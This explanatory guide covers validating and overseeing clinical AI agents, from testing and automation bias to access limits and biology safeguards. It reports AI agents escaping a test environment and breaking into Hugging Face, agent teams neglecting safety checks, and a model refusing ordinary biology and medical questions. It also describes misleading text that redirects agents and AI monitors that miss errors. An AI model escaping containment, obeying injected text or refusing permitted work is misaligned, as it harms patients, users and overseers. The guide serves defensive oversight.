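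An independent tester could choose the cases and hide emergencies in some of them. The tester could also ask clinicians to review a random sample of calls that nobody flagged, without telling them which version they are hearing. If they found no serious error in 3,000 of these calls, a hospital would have good reason to believe that the true rate of serious errors was below 1 in 1,000. The tests could include the hospital's own patients and accents, which a national study may barely cover.

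### The hospital's own past records

A hospital can also run a system on old cases and compare its output with what happened to the patients. This can reveal that a system which worked elsewhere doesn't work on local records, as happened with Epic's sepsis model.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating it early saves lives. Epic's model gave hospital patients a regularly updated score for their risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that when comparing a patient who develops sepsis with one who doesn't, the model gives the first patient a higher score 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

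*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an accuracy of 0.63. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Epic objected that the study had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

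Part of the problem was that the model used signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as orders for antibiotics. Even an accurate prediction is of little use if the doctor has already recognised sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later measured the effect of timing at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The accuracy was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

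Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The health news site STAT reported that Epic had changed its definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders and begun advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. The Michigan figures are therefore weak evidence of how the current version performs, but they are still a good reason to test locally. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality advises hospitals to ask suppliers for validation data and known failures, and to compare a tool's performance in use with the supplier's figures.

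For each old case, testers should give the system only the information available at the time and shouldn't assume the old decision was right. If the renewal agent disagrees with a past pharmacist, two other pharmacists can judge the case without knowing which decision was whose. They should also review a sample of cases where the agent and the pharmacist agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. Old records can't show how a patient would have answered a question that nobody asked.

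### Why a good test can give mostly false alarms

The share of alerts that are right depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose a system detects 90% of the people who have a condition (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). Here is what happens when it checks 10,000 people:

| | 10% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 1,000 | 100 |
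| Correct alerts (90% of them) | 900 | 90 |
| People without it | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False alerts (5% of them) | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 900 of 1,350, or 67% | 90 of 585, or 15% |

The system has the same sensitivity and specificity in both columns. Developers often test on a set in which half the people are ill, where 95% of this system's alerts would be correct. A hospital should therefore ask for sensitivity and specificity, then use its own prevalence to calculate the share of alerts that would be correct. Sensitivity and specificity can also change between hospitals, for example if one sees patients at an earlier stage of disease, so the hospital still needs to test the system locally.

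In the 1% column, raising specificity to 99% would make 48% of alerts correct. Raising the alert threshold is the usual way to do this, but it also makes the system miss more people who are ill.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the hospital connects the system to live records without letting it change anything, and logs what it would have done. Pharmacists handle each renewal request as usual, and someone later compares their decisions with the system's. The pharmacists shouldn't see the system's output, because it might influence them and spoil the comparison.

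Testing on live data can reveal faults that a replay of old cases misses. For example, potassium results might reach the agent's database six hours after the laboratory reports them. In a replay, every result is already there and the agent makes no mistakes. In shadow mode, it would renew lisinopril at ten in the morning for a patient whose dangerous potassium result had come back at eight. Shadow mode also shows how much work the agent would leave for pharmacists. If it would pass on 20 of 100 requests a day, the clinic can check whether its pharmacists have time for them.

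In shadow mode, nobody acts on the system's outputs, so it can't show whether staff would trust them too much or ignore them, or whether patients would be healthier. Answering those questions requires a trial with live patients. Shadow mode also works less well for agents than for risk scores. If an agent would ask a patient about dizziness, the patient never gets the question, so the steps that depend on the answer can't be tested. Those steps have to be tested with simulated patients.

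The hospital must also decide in advance what to do if the system detects something that staff have missed. It would be wrong to store a warning about a potassium of 6.4 mmol/L and let the patient come to harm. One solution is for a clinician outside the patient's care team to check the most serious warnings the same day and step in if necessary. The testers should record each intervention, because it changes what happens to the patient.

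### Patient groups, languages and sites

A good average can hide poor performance in a small group. If a system detects 95% of cases among English speakers, who make up 90% of patients, and 65% among everyone else, its overall sensitivity is 92%. Public benchmarks are little help in finding such gaps. *InclusionMed* could identify the country for 338 of its 1,034 tasks, and 318 of those were set in the United States.

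A voice agent can get a patient's words wrong before its model starts reasoning about them. Mukherjee and colleagues describe software that transcribed the Spanish "sí" as the letter C, which could turn a patient's confirmation into nonsense. They also report that general Arabic speech recognition often gets more than 30% of the words in medication names wrong. Testers should listen to recordings as well as read transcripts, because a transcript with the wrong drug name can look normal.

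The 3/*n* rule applies to each group separately. If 5% of 3,000 failure-free cases involve Spanish speakers, only 150 do, and the failure rate for Spanish speakers could be as high as 2%. The clinic can include more Spanish speakers, or repeat a case, changing only the language, age, sex or ethnic group. If the advice changes for no medical reason, the clinic has found a fault without testing thousands of patients.

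Sites need separate tests because they may use different laboratory units, brand names or working routines. A hospital group that can't test everywhere should start with the sites that differ most from the one where the system was developed.

### Setting pass marks in advance

People who have spent months on a project will find reasons to accept a disappointing result. The clinic should therefore write down its pass marks, the number of cases and the definition of a serious failure before anyone sees the results. It can start from the harm it is willing to accept. If it handles 20,000 renewals a year and wants fewer than 20 unsafe ones, it needs a rate below 1 in 1,000. Its plan might look like this:

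| Test | Cases | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients with a hidden danger, such as pregnancy | 300 | The agent passes every one to a pharmacist |
| Past requests | 3,000 | No unsafe renewals, and it passes on no more than 15% of the safe requests |
| Live requests in shadow mode | 3,000, or six weeks at 100 per working day | The same, and it has every required test result in time |
| Each main language and site | At least 300 | No unsafe renewals |

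The 15% limit is there because an agent could avoid every unsafe renewal by passing all requests to a pharmacist, but it would then be useless.

Allowing repeated attempts makes an unsafe agent more likely to pass the test. An agent that averages one unsafe renewal per 1,000 cases has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without one. If the clinic lets it try five times, with new cases each time, the chance that it passes at least once is about 23%. The plan should limit the number of attempts and require an explanation for each failure.

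A test that allows no failures can also reject a good agent. An agent that makes an unsafe renewal once in 10,000 cases would still fail the 3,000-case test about 26% of the time. The clinic could instead test about 4,750 cases and allow one failure, which gives the same assurance that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. The good agent would then fail the test only about 8% of the time. But the clinic has to choose this version before testing starts.

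### What to compare the system with

The pass mark depends on whether the clinic compares the agent with no care, an average clinician or perfection. No care is the easiest standard to beat. The NOHARM study calculated that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of its cases, more than any model tested. A hospital using this standard would have to accept the model with a 24.6% severe-harm rate, even if its patients could see a specialist the following week.

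People without a clinician often have other sources of help, too. The control group in Bean and colleagues' study used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. Their odds of identifying a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. A comparison with no help at all could have made these chatbots look useful, though newer ones may do better.

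An average clinician is the right standard when a system would take over work that staff do now. The clinic should give both the same cases and count errors by severity. If pharmacists make five minor errors and one serious error per 1,000 renewals, and the agent makes one minor and two serious errors, the agent makes half as many errors but is more dangerous. Clinicians' performance also depends on the tools they have. In the NOHARM team's randomised study of 101 physicians, those with access to AI wrote better plans than those without, though worse than the leading models alone. A hospital considering an autonomous system should therefore compare it with clinicians who use AI as well as with those who don't.

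Requiring an agent to make no errors is too strict for decisions that need judgement, since no clinician would meet that standard, but it is reasonable for anything ordinary software can guarantee. For example, a simple program can block every renewal for a patient whose latest potassium result is above 5.5 mmol/L, so the clinic has no reason to accept even one such renewal from the agent.

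## Making human review work

An agent that passes every test will still make some mistakes with real patients, and most organisations plan to catch them by having a person check its work. But reviewers also miss errors, and checking takes more staff time than a manager might expect. An organisation therefore has to decide which cases reviewers check, when they check them and what information they see.

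### Four forms of review

A person can approve every action before it takes effect, review all actions or a sample afterwards, or handle only the cases that the agent escalates. Suppose the clinic's renewal agent receives 100 requests a day and escalates 20 of them to a pharmacist, and each check takes 106 seconds. That was the median time per decision in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment in which 228 physicians decided how to treat difficult written cases. Renewing a prescription is a simpler decision than treating sepsis, but the pharmacist still has to open the record and read it.

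| Form of review | Pharmacist's time per day | Delay for the patient | When the pharmacist can see an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every renewal | About 3 hours | Until the pharmacist reaches the request | Before it takes effect |
| Handle escalated cases, read all the others afterwards | About 3 hours | Only for escalated cases | Hours later |
| Handle escalated cases, read 10 of the other 80 afterwards | 53 minutes | Only for escalated cases | Up to a week later for one error in eight; never for the rest |
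| Handle escalated cases only | 35 minutes | Only for escalated cases | Never, if the agent didn't escalate the case |

Approval in advance is safest for actions that staff can't undo, but a patient who requests a renewal on Friday evening may run out of tablets before staff can approve it on Monday. Reviewing every action afterwards takes staff just as long and suits actions they can reverse, such as a renewal the patient hasn't collected yet. Reviewing only a sample protects few individual patients and is mainly useful for showing how often the agent makes mistakes.

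Reviewing only escalated cases saves the most time, but nobody reviews the cases the agent wrongly treats as routine. Escalation can also affect the clinician's judgement. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat written cases of patients with breathing failure. On the conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with its predictions. When the AI withheld those predictions and told clinicians it was deferring to them, accuracy recovered only partly, and they left more patients without a treatment they needed. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. An escalation message should probably give the reason for escalating, such as "no potassium result since March".

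### Information, authority and time

A reviewer needs enough information to recognise an error, the authority to stop it, and the time to do so before it harms someone.

A screen that shows only the agent's final answer doesn't give the reviewer the information needed to check it. Suppose a patient types "I get dizzy when I stand up" into the clinic's app, and the agent summarises this as "no new problems". The pharmacist's screen shows "Renew lisinopril 10 mg for 90 days. All checks passed." Even a careful pharmacist would approve it. A better screen would show the patient's own words, the latest blood pressure, potassium and kidney results with their dates, and anything the agent looked for but didn't find. The pharmacist would then see the dizziness next to a low blood pressure reading.

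Citations help, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

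When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The numbers are small, and physicians whom the AI had already convinced may have judged its sources more favorably. Still, reviewers should check whether a source applies to the patient, as well as whether it agrees with the AI's answer.

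A reviewer can lack authority even when the screen has a "reject" button. If approving a draft takes one click and rejecting it means filling out a ten-minute form, a busy pharmacist will approve borderline drafts. The pharmacist should also be able to pause the agent when the same error keeps appearing.

Time is the easiest condition to check. If the clinic gives a pharmacist one hour to approve 100 drafts, each draft gets 36 seconds. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts were given AI advice while estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

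### How doctors respond to wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment on automation bias in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Real products make far fewer errors than this, and no patient depended on the answers, so these figures don't show how often automation bias occurs in practice.

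Using AI can also lead radiologists to miss cancers that the AI misses. Sánchez describes a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors.

Training doesn't seem to be enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73.3% on average, compared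 with 84.9% for the others. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced automation bias.

A trial of AI for lung pathology had more reassuring results. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate with AI in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). But the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, and pathologists adopted its error in 12 of those 120 (10%). The 10% rate is a better guide to how people handle a wrong answer, though it is still far lower than in the mammogram experiment.

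*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which an analysis couldn't distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying from it, but may also mean that it had little influence on their decisions. Sánchez adds that in another experiment, wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert, which may mean that people are bad at resisting confident advice whatever its source.

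Researchers are testing ways to keep physicians from relying too much on AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a trial of colour-coded signals showing confidence in the AI's answers. Such signals could mislead physicians if a wrong answer appeared in green.

### Do reviewers lose their skills?

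Regular use of AI may weaken the skills that people need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In the three months before, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648 (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

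This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall. The two groups of patients differed somewhat, and the study didn't report how long the endoscopists spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy, which matters most for preventing cancer, hardly changed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no clear loss of skill after endoscopists stopped using AI. The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced endoscopists found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after.

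Both studies could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian result is also imprecise, as its confidence interval for experienced endoscopists includes a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a third study reassuring. According to Pedersen and colleagues, endoscopists in that study maintained their detection rates without AI over three years, though doctors may improve over that time anyway.

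A hospital can measure this itself by having reviewers handle some cases without AI each month. That would also keep them in practice for days when the system is down.

### Doctor alone, AI alone, or both

Adding a doctor to an AI system doesn't always make it more accurate. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that GPT-4 didn't save them a significant amount of time.

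GPT-4 is now very old, but newer studies have found a similar gap. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Again, physicians with AI weren't clearly better than AI alone. In the NOHARM team's study of 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues gave participants GPT-5.4, but the physicians often left out useful recommendations it made. If they had included these, their combined plans would have been better than either the physicians' own or the AI's.

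AI can still be very valuable to doctors working outside their own field. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), physicians' plans for specialist cases followed 30.2% of guideline recommendations without AI and 60.4% with it. The physicians often accepted only some of the AI's suggestions. One physician, for example, refused to start a thyroid drug before a confirmatory test.

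The best results for people working with AI come from narrower tasks, such as breast screening in the MASAI trial. Sánchez suggests this is because a radiologist can check a marked area just by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation, but it fits the results.

### When review makes decisions worse

Once an AI system is more accurate than its reviewers, they can lower its accuracy by overruling correct decisions. Suppose the system is right in 920 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects half of its 80 errors but wrongly overrules 10% of its correct decisions. The reviewer fixes 40 cases and spoils 92, so accuracy falls from 92% to 86.8%.

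Most of these experiments, however, used written cases, for which someone had already collected the facts. A clinician can examine a real patient and may know things that aren't in the record. Some errors also matter more than others. If the reviewer delays 92 safe renewals by a day and stops 40 dangerous ones, patients are probably better off. A hospital can overrule fewer correct AI decisions by sending disagreements to a second clinician.

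These replies justify giving people the power to stop dangerous actions, but they are a less convincing argument for having a person decide every case again, especially as AI improves.

A better model can also leave patients no safer if reviewers become less alert. Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions, of which 2% are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. The hospital then replaces it with a model that is wrong 0.5% of the time. Reviewers now see so few errors that they catch only 20%:

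| | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 200 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 160 | 10 |
| Errors that reach patients | 40 | 40 |
| Hours of review per error caught, at 106 seconds per decision | 1.8 | 29 |

These catch rates are only illustrative, but other industries have had the same problem. AHRQ notes that when autopilots became common in the 1970s and 1980s, pilots missed warnings, trusted the automation too much and lost manual skills. Reviewers can also add errors. With the better model, they would cause more errors than they prevented if they wrongly overruled 11 of the 9,950 correct decisions.

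### Measuring the catch rate

The hospital in this example would know that its reviewers had caught 10 errors, but not how many they had missed. The model made about 12 errors if reviewers catch 80% of them, and 50 if they catch 20%. The hospital can measure this catch rate by planting test cases, which are drafts with known errors, in the reviewers' normal work. The catch rate is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

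The renewal clinic could add one wrong draft each working day, such as a renewal for an invented patient whose potassium is too high. After ten weeks it would have 50 results. If pharmacists caught 40, the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%.

The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, and the software must block drafts that contain them even if the pharmacist approves them. Pharmacists should know that the clinic plants errors, but not which drafts contain them. Knowing this may make them more alert, although the clinic would then have to keep planting errors to maintain the effect. A second pharmacist should also reread a sample of rejected drafts, because planted errors don't measure how often reviewers reject correct work.

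### Software that checks the agent

Software can check every action without getting tired or bored. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe a system from Duke University that puts fixed rules between an agent and a hospital's other software. When the agent proposes an action, such as referring a patient to a nursing facility, ClinGuard checks five things in order:

1. The agent has permission to do this and to use the patient's data.
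2. Every claim points to a source.
3. The action follows the hospital's and the insurer's rules.
4. The proposal is complete and consistent.
5. A named person is responsible for it, and has signed it if the risk requires that.

ClinGuard then approves the action, returns it for revision, blocks it or escalates it to staff. It gives the same verdict every time it applies the same rules to the same data, so a hospital can test it like ordinary software. But rules catch only the problems that someone thought of. A rule can block a renewal when potassium is above 5.5 mmol/L, but recognising that "the room spins when I get up" is a new symptom requires interpretation. ClinGuard's developers have tested it only on old records, and they don't claim that it makes care safer or saves work.

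A related system reportedly intercepted all 162 staged attacks in a demonstration. Nobody tested it on harmless messages, so a system that blocked everything would have got the same score. A hospital buying a checker should ask how often it blocks correct actions.

A more ambitious approach uses AI to supervise AI. ARPA-H, the US agency that funds the ADVOCATE programme, reports that Stanford University is building a supervisor for the programme's heart-failure agents. It has three stages, each of which uses more computing power than the one before:

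1. A filter looks for outliers, which might include a dose change unlike those for similar patients.
2. A set of rules screens for unsafe actions.
3. An auditing agent researches the case in depth and gives reasons for its verdict on each claim, which people can inspect.

Starting with checks that use few resources makes it practical to monitor every patient. But if the auditing agent receives only flagged cases, it will miss wrong recommendations that look ordinary. Also sending it a small random sample of unflagged cases would show how often this happens.

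A model that reviews an agent's decisions may also make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, and the reviewing model misses 10% of errors at random. Then 20 errors get through. But if half of the 200 errors come from outdated dosing advice that both models learned in training, the reviewing model misses all 100 of those and 10 of the others, so 110 get through.

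A second model can be worth having. Wu and colleagues found that teams of AI models did better on the NOHARM benchmark than general-purpose models working alone. The second model may catch more of the agent's errors if it comes from another supplier or works from the original records instead of the agent's summary. The hospital should then test it on errors the agent has made, because errors invented by testers might be easier to catch.

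### When no agent takes responsibility

Adding more agents can make a system less safe if each one attends only to its own part. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. They asked AI agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost of care to $1,000 per patient or less. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

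In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the software was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and about 5 points or less for two less capable ones. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A hospital therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the same team on another task.

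Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed sepsis cases and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety, and neither did group chat.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and make one coding agent responsible for meeting it, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. On the news task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, for which it only partly closed the gap.

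The study used only Anthropic's models, and its agents built software instead of treating patients. A hospital that connects several agents can still use the same remedy and make one agent responsible for checking the combined result. The study's safety lead used the same model as the rest of its team, so it could have missed the same problems they did. A hospital could use a different model for that role. It should also give a named staff member the authority to stop the whole system.

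## Limiting access to patient data, tools and biological capabilities

Reviewers and checking software both miss some harmful actions, but an agent can't normally take an action that its account doesn't allow. Security engineers therefore give each user or program only the access its task requires, a rule called *least privilege*. Regulators set no minimum requirements for agents' permissions, so an organisation has to draw up its own list for each agent.

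### What two agents need

Suppose a drug company uses an agent to analyse a Phase 2 trial. Its list would look very different from that of the clinic's renewal agent:

| | Trial-analysis agent | Prescription-renewal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The protocol, the analysis plan and a copy of the coded results | For the patient making the request: medication and allergy lists, a year of blood-pressure, kidney and potassium results, and answers in the app |
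| Write | Code, tables and a draft report, in its own folder | A note in the record that it renewed or escalated the request |
| Send | A message to the trial's statistician | A 90-day renewal of lisinopril or amlodipine at the same dose, to the patient's pharmacy; escalated cases, to a pharmacist |
| Denied | Patients' names, the original database, the internet, and the list of who received the drug until the data are final | Other patients' records, clinic notes, other drugs, dose changes, email, and dismissing interaction warnings |

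The trial-analysis agent works on a copy of the data so that the original is safe if it deletes something. It can't see who received the drug because it may have to decide which odd results to exclude, and knowing the treatment could bias those decisions.

The renewal agent should have access to only one patient's record at a time. If the clinic, with 40,000 patients, gives the agent a pharmacist's login, a fault could expose all of their records. If the record system instead opens only the record of the patient making the request and closes it afterwards, the agent can reach the records of about 100 patients a day.

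Too little access also causes errors. When an agent lacks a fact it needs, the team should add that item to the agent's access list instead of giving it the whole record. Someone should then try every action in the "Denied" row from the agent's account, and repeat this after each software update.

### Accounts, patient identities and logs

Each agent needs its own account. If it uses a pharmacist's, the log can't show which of them sent a prescription, and the clinic can't revoke the agent's access without also revoking the pharmacist's.

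An agent can often work without patients' identities. For the trial analysis, a program can replace names and record numbers with codes and store the key elsewhere. It can also shift all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, so a liver test two weeks after the first dose stays two weeks after it. The renewal agent's prescriptions must carry the patient's name, but ordinary software can add it after the language model has finished. The model needs only the patient's age, medicines, results and answers.

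Masking doesn't make data anonymous. If software removes 99% of the names from 10,000 clinic notes that contain five names each, 500 names remain. A rare disease can also help identify a patient. A disease that affects one person in 50,000 would affect about eight people in a region of 400,000, and sex and approximate age might be enough to identify each of them. The organisation should therefore keep protecting masked records as patient data.

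The log should include the agent's trajectory and every action the system refused. Repeated refusals can be an early sign that an agent has misunderstood its task. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends logs that reveal any tampering, with personal details removed where necessary. Leaving those details in would make the log a second, less protected copy of the patient record.

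### Spending limits, action limits and a stop control

An agent can repeat a mistake quickly. If a fault made the renewal agent work through last year's requests again, sending one renewal every two seconds, it would send 1,800 in an hour. The clinic normally needs about eight an hour, so it could set a limit of 20 an hour. When the agent reaches the limit, the software should alert a pharmacist and pass on the waiting requests, because those patients still need their tablets. Similarly, a spending limit could stop the trial-analysis agent from running up a large bill by retrying a failed calculation all night.

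Staff also need a way to stop the agent. The control should cut off the agent's account, since a malfunctioning agent may not follow an instruction to stop. It should also hold renewals the pharmacy hasn't yet handed out and return unfinished requests to staff.

The clinic should practise this, including at a weekend, because a drill might reveal that the only person who can disable accounts doesn't work on Saturdays. With a limit of 20 renewals an hour, a fault that staff stop within an hour leaves at most 20 renewals to check. A fault that starts at nine on Friday evening and can't be stopped until nine on Monday morning could leave 1,200 to check.

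### When text misleads an agent

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and can't reliably distinguish them. An agent might still follow an old note saying "renew everything without review until the clinic reopens", which was meant for staff during a flood. Someone could also deliberately put misleading text in an email, document or web page. An agent may act on such text, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since repaired, through which a malicious email could have exposed sensitive data without the user doing anything.

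Filters for suspicious text help, but they miss some of it. If a filter stops 95% of 1,000 misleading messages, the agent still reads 50, and its permissions determine how much harm those messages can do. The programmer Simon Willison advises against giving one agent private data, text from outsiders and a way to send information out, because together they make a leak possible. The trial-analysis agent has only private data. The renewal agent has all three, since patients write to it and it writes to pharmacies. However, it can send only a fixed form, and only to a pharmacy already in the patient's record.

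Another safeguard is to compare each proposed action with the task. Burugupalli and colleagues describe Task Shield, a research system that limits an agent to actions the user's task requires. They note that it wasn't designed for regulated drug development, so a company would have to test it on its own work. A fixed rule can provide some of the same protection, for example by blocking any renewal that the patient hasn't requested.

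In July 2026, AI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which is a reason to plan for any single safeguard to fail. The trial company could keep the key to patients' identities on a system the agent's network can't reach, so a mistake in the agent's permissions wouldn't expose the key.

### Staff who use unapproved AI

Permissions don't protect patient records that staff paste into a chatbot on their own phones. In late 2025, Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical software, surveyed just over 500 US health workers and administrators. About 40% knew of colleagues using unapproved AI tools, and nearly 20% had used one themselves. The second figure may be too low, because people tend to under-report breaking rules. The most common reason was to work faster, and some said the approved tools were worse or that they had no approved tools.

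These staff are mostly trying to get through their work, but the hospital can't see what data they share or check the answers they rely on. It may also lack the contract with the supplier that privacy law often requires.

A ban leaves staff with the same paperwork and a reason to hide their use of AI. An approved tool with a contract and logs lets them save the same time more safely. The argument for supplying one rests mostly on common sense, since little direct evidence compares the two approaches. Supplying a tool also doesn't ensure that staff will use it. In the UCLA trial, physicians used their AI scribes in only about a third of visits. The hospital should ask staff which tasks they use their own tools for, and check that the approved one does those tasks about as well. It still needs a clear rule against putting identifiable records into any other tool.

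An approved tool can also drive staff away by refusing ordinary medical questions, as one leading model did in the summer of 2026.

### Why developers restrict biological requests

Knowledge that helps scientists design medicines can also help someone misuse biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. AI developers often can't tell from a request whether the person wants to treat a disease or cause one.

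Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 but blocked it from answering almost all biology questions. A *classifier*, a smaller AI system, screened requests and sent biological ones to a weaker model, Opus. The company expected this to affect many legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The News International published *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) the day after the launch, and AIChief's *Claude Fable dodges the powerhouse of the cell* describes Fable declining to discuss mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy.

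In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer of these switches in its own tests. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now usually reach the stronger model. But Anthropic still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and said Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that biology and chemistry researchers at verified academic laboratories would also be limited to Opus-class models for now.

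OpenAI also restricts some biological work in its standard models. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial projects. Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls for extra safeguards on models that could significantly help someone develop biological weapons. A laboratory that uses Gemini should ask Google which requests it restricts and whether verified researchers can get wider access.

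Switching models partway through a task also affects validation. If 5% of an agent's steps go to a weaker model, and the steps are independent, about 64% of twenty-step runs will include at least one step by the weaker model. A laboratory that tested only the stronger model would be relying on a system it hadn't tested. The laboratory's log should record which model handled each step.

### How an institution gets access

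Both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer stronger biological capabilities to organisations they have vetted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model is the same underneath as Fable 5.2, and life scientists can apply for it through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program. The programme also offers Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards, which may be enough for some laboratories. In a test of designing proteins to bind a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%.

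OpenAI offers two routes to biological capabilities. One loosens the restrictions on its main models. The other gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery that has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since 11 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

The conditions in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* and, for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's *Request access* show what an institution should prepare:

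| Subject | What it must show | What it must then control |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is applying, for which organisation and with what authority | Tell OpenAI if any answer on the form changes |
| Purpose | Legitimate research that fits the institution's mission | Use the model only for the approved activities |
| People | A way to report misconduct, and checks on staff who could misuse their access | Review who has access, and remove it promptly when someone no longer needs it |
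| Responsibility | A named person in charge of safety and oversight | Under the route for the main models, report suspected misuse within 24 hours |

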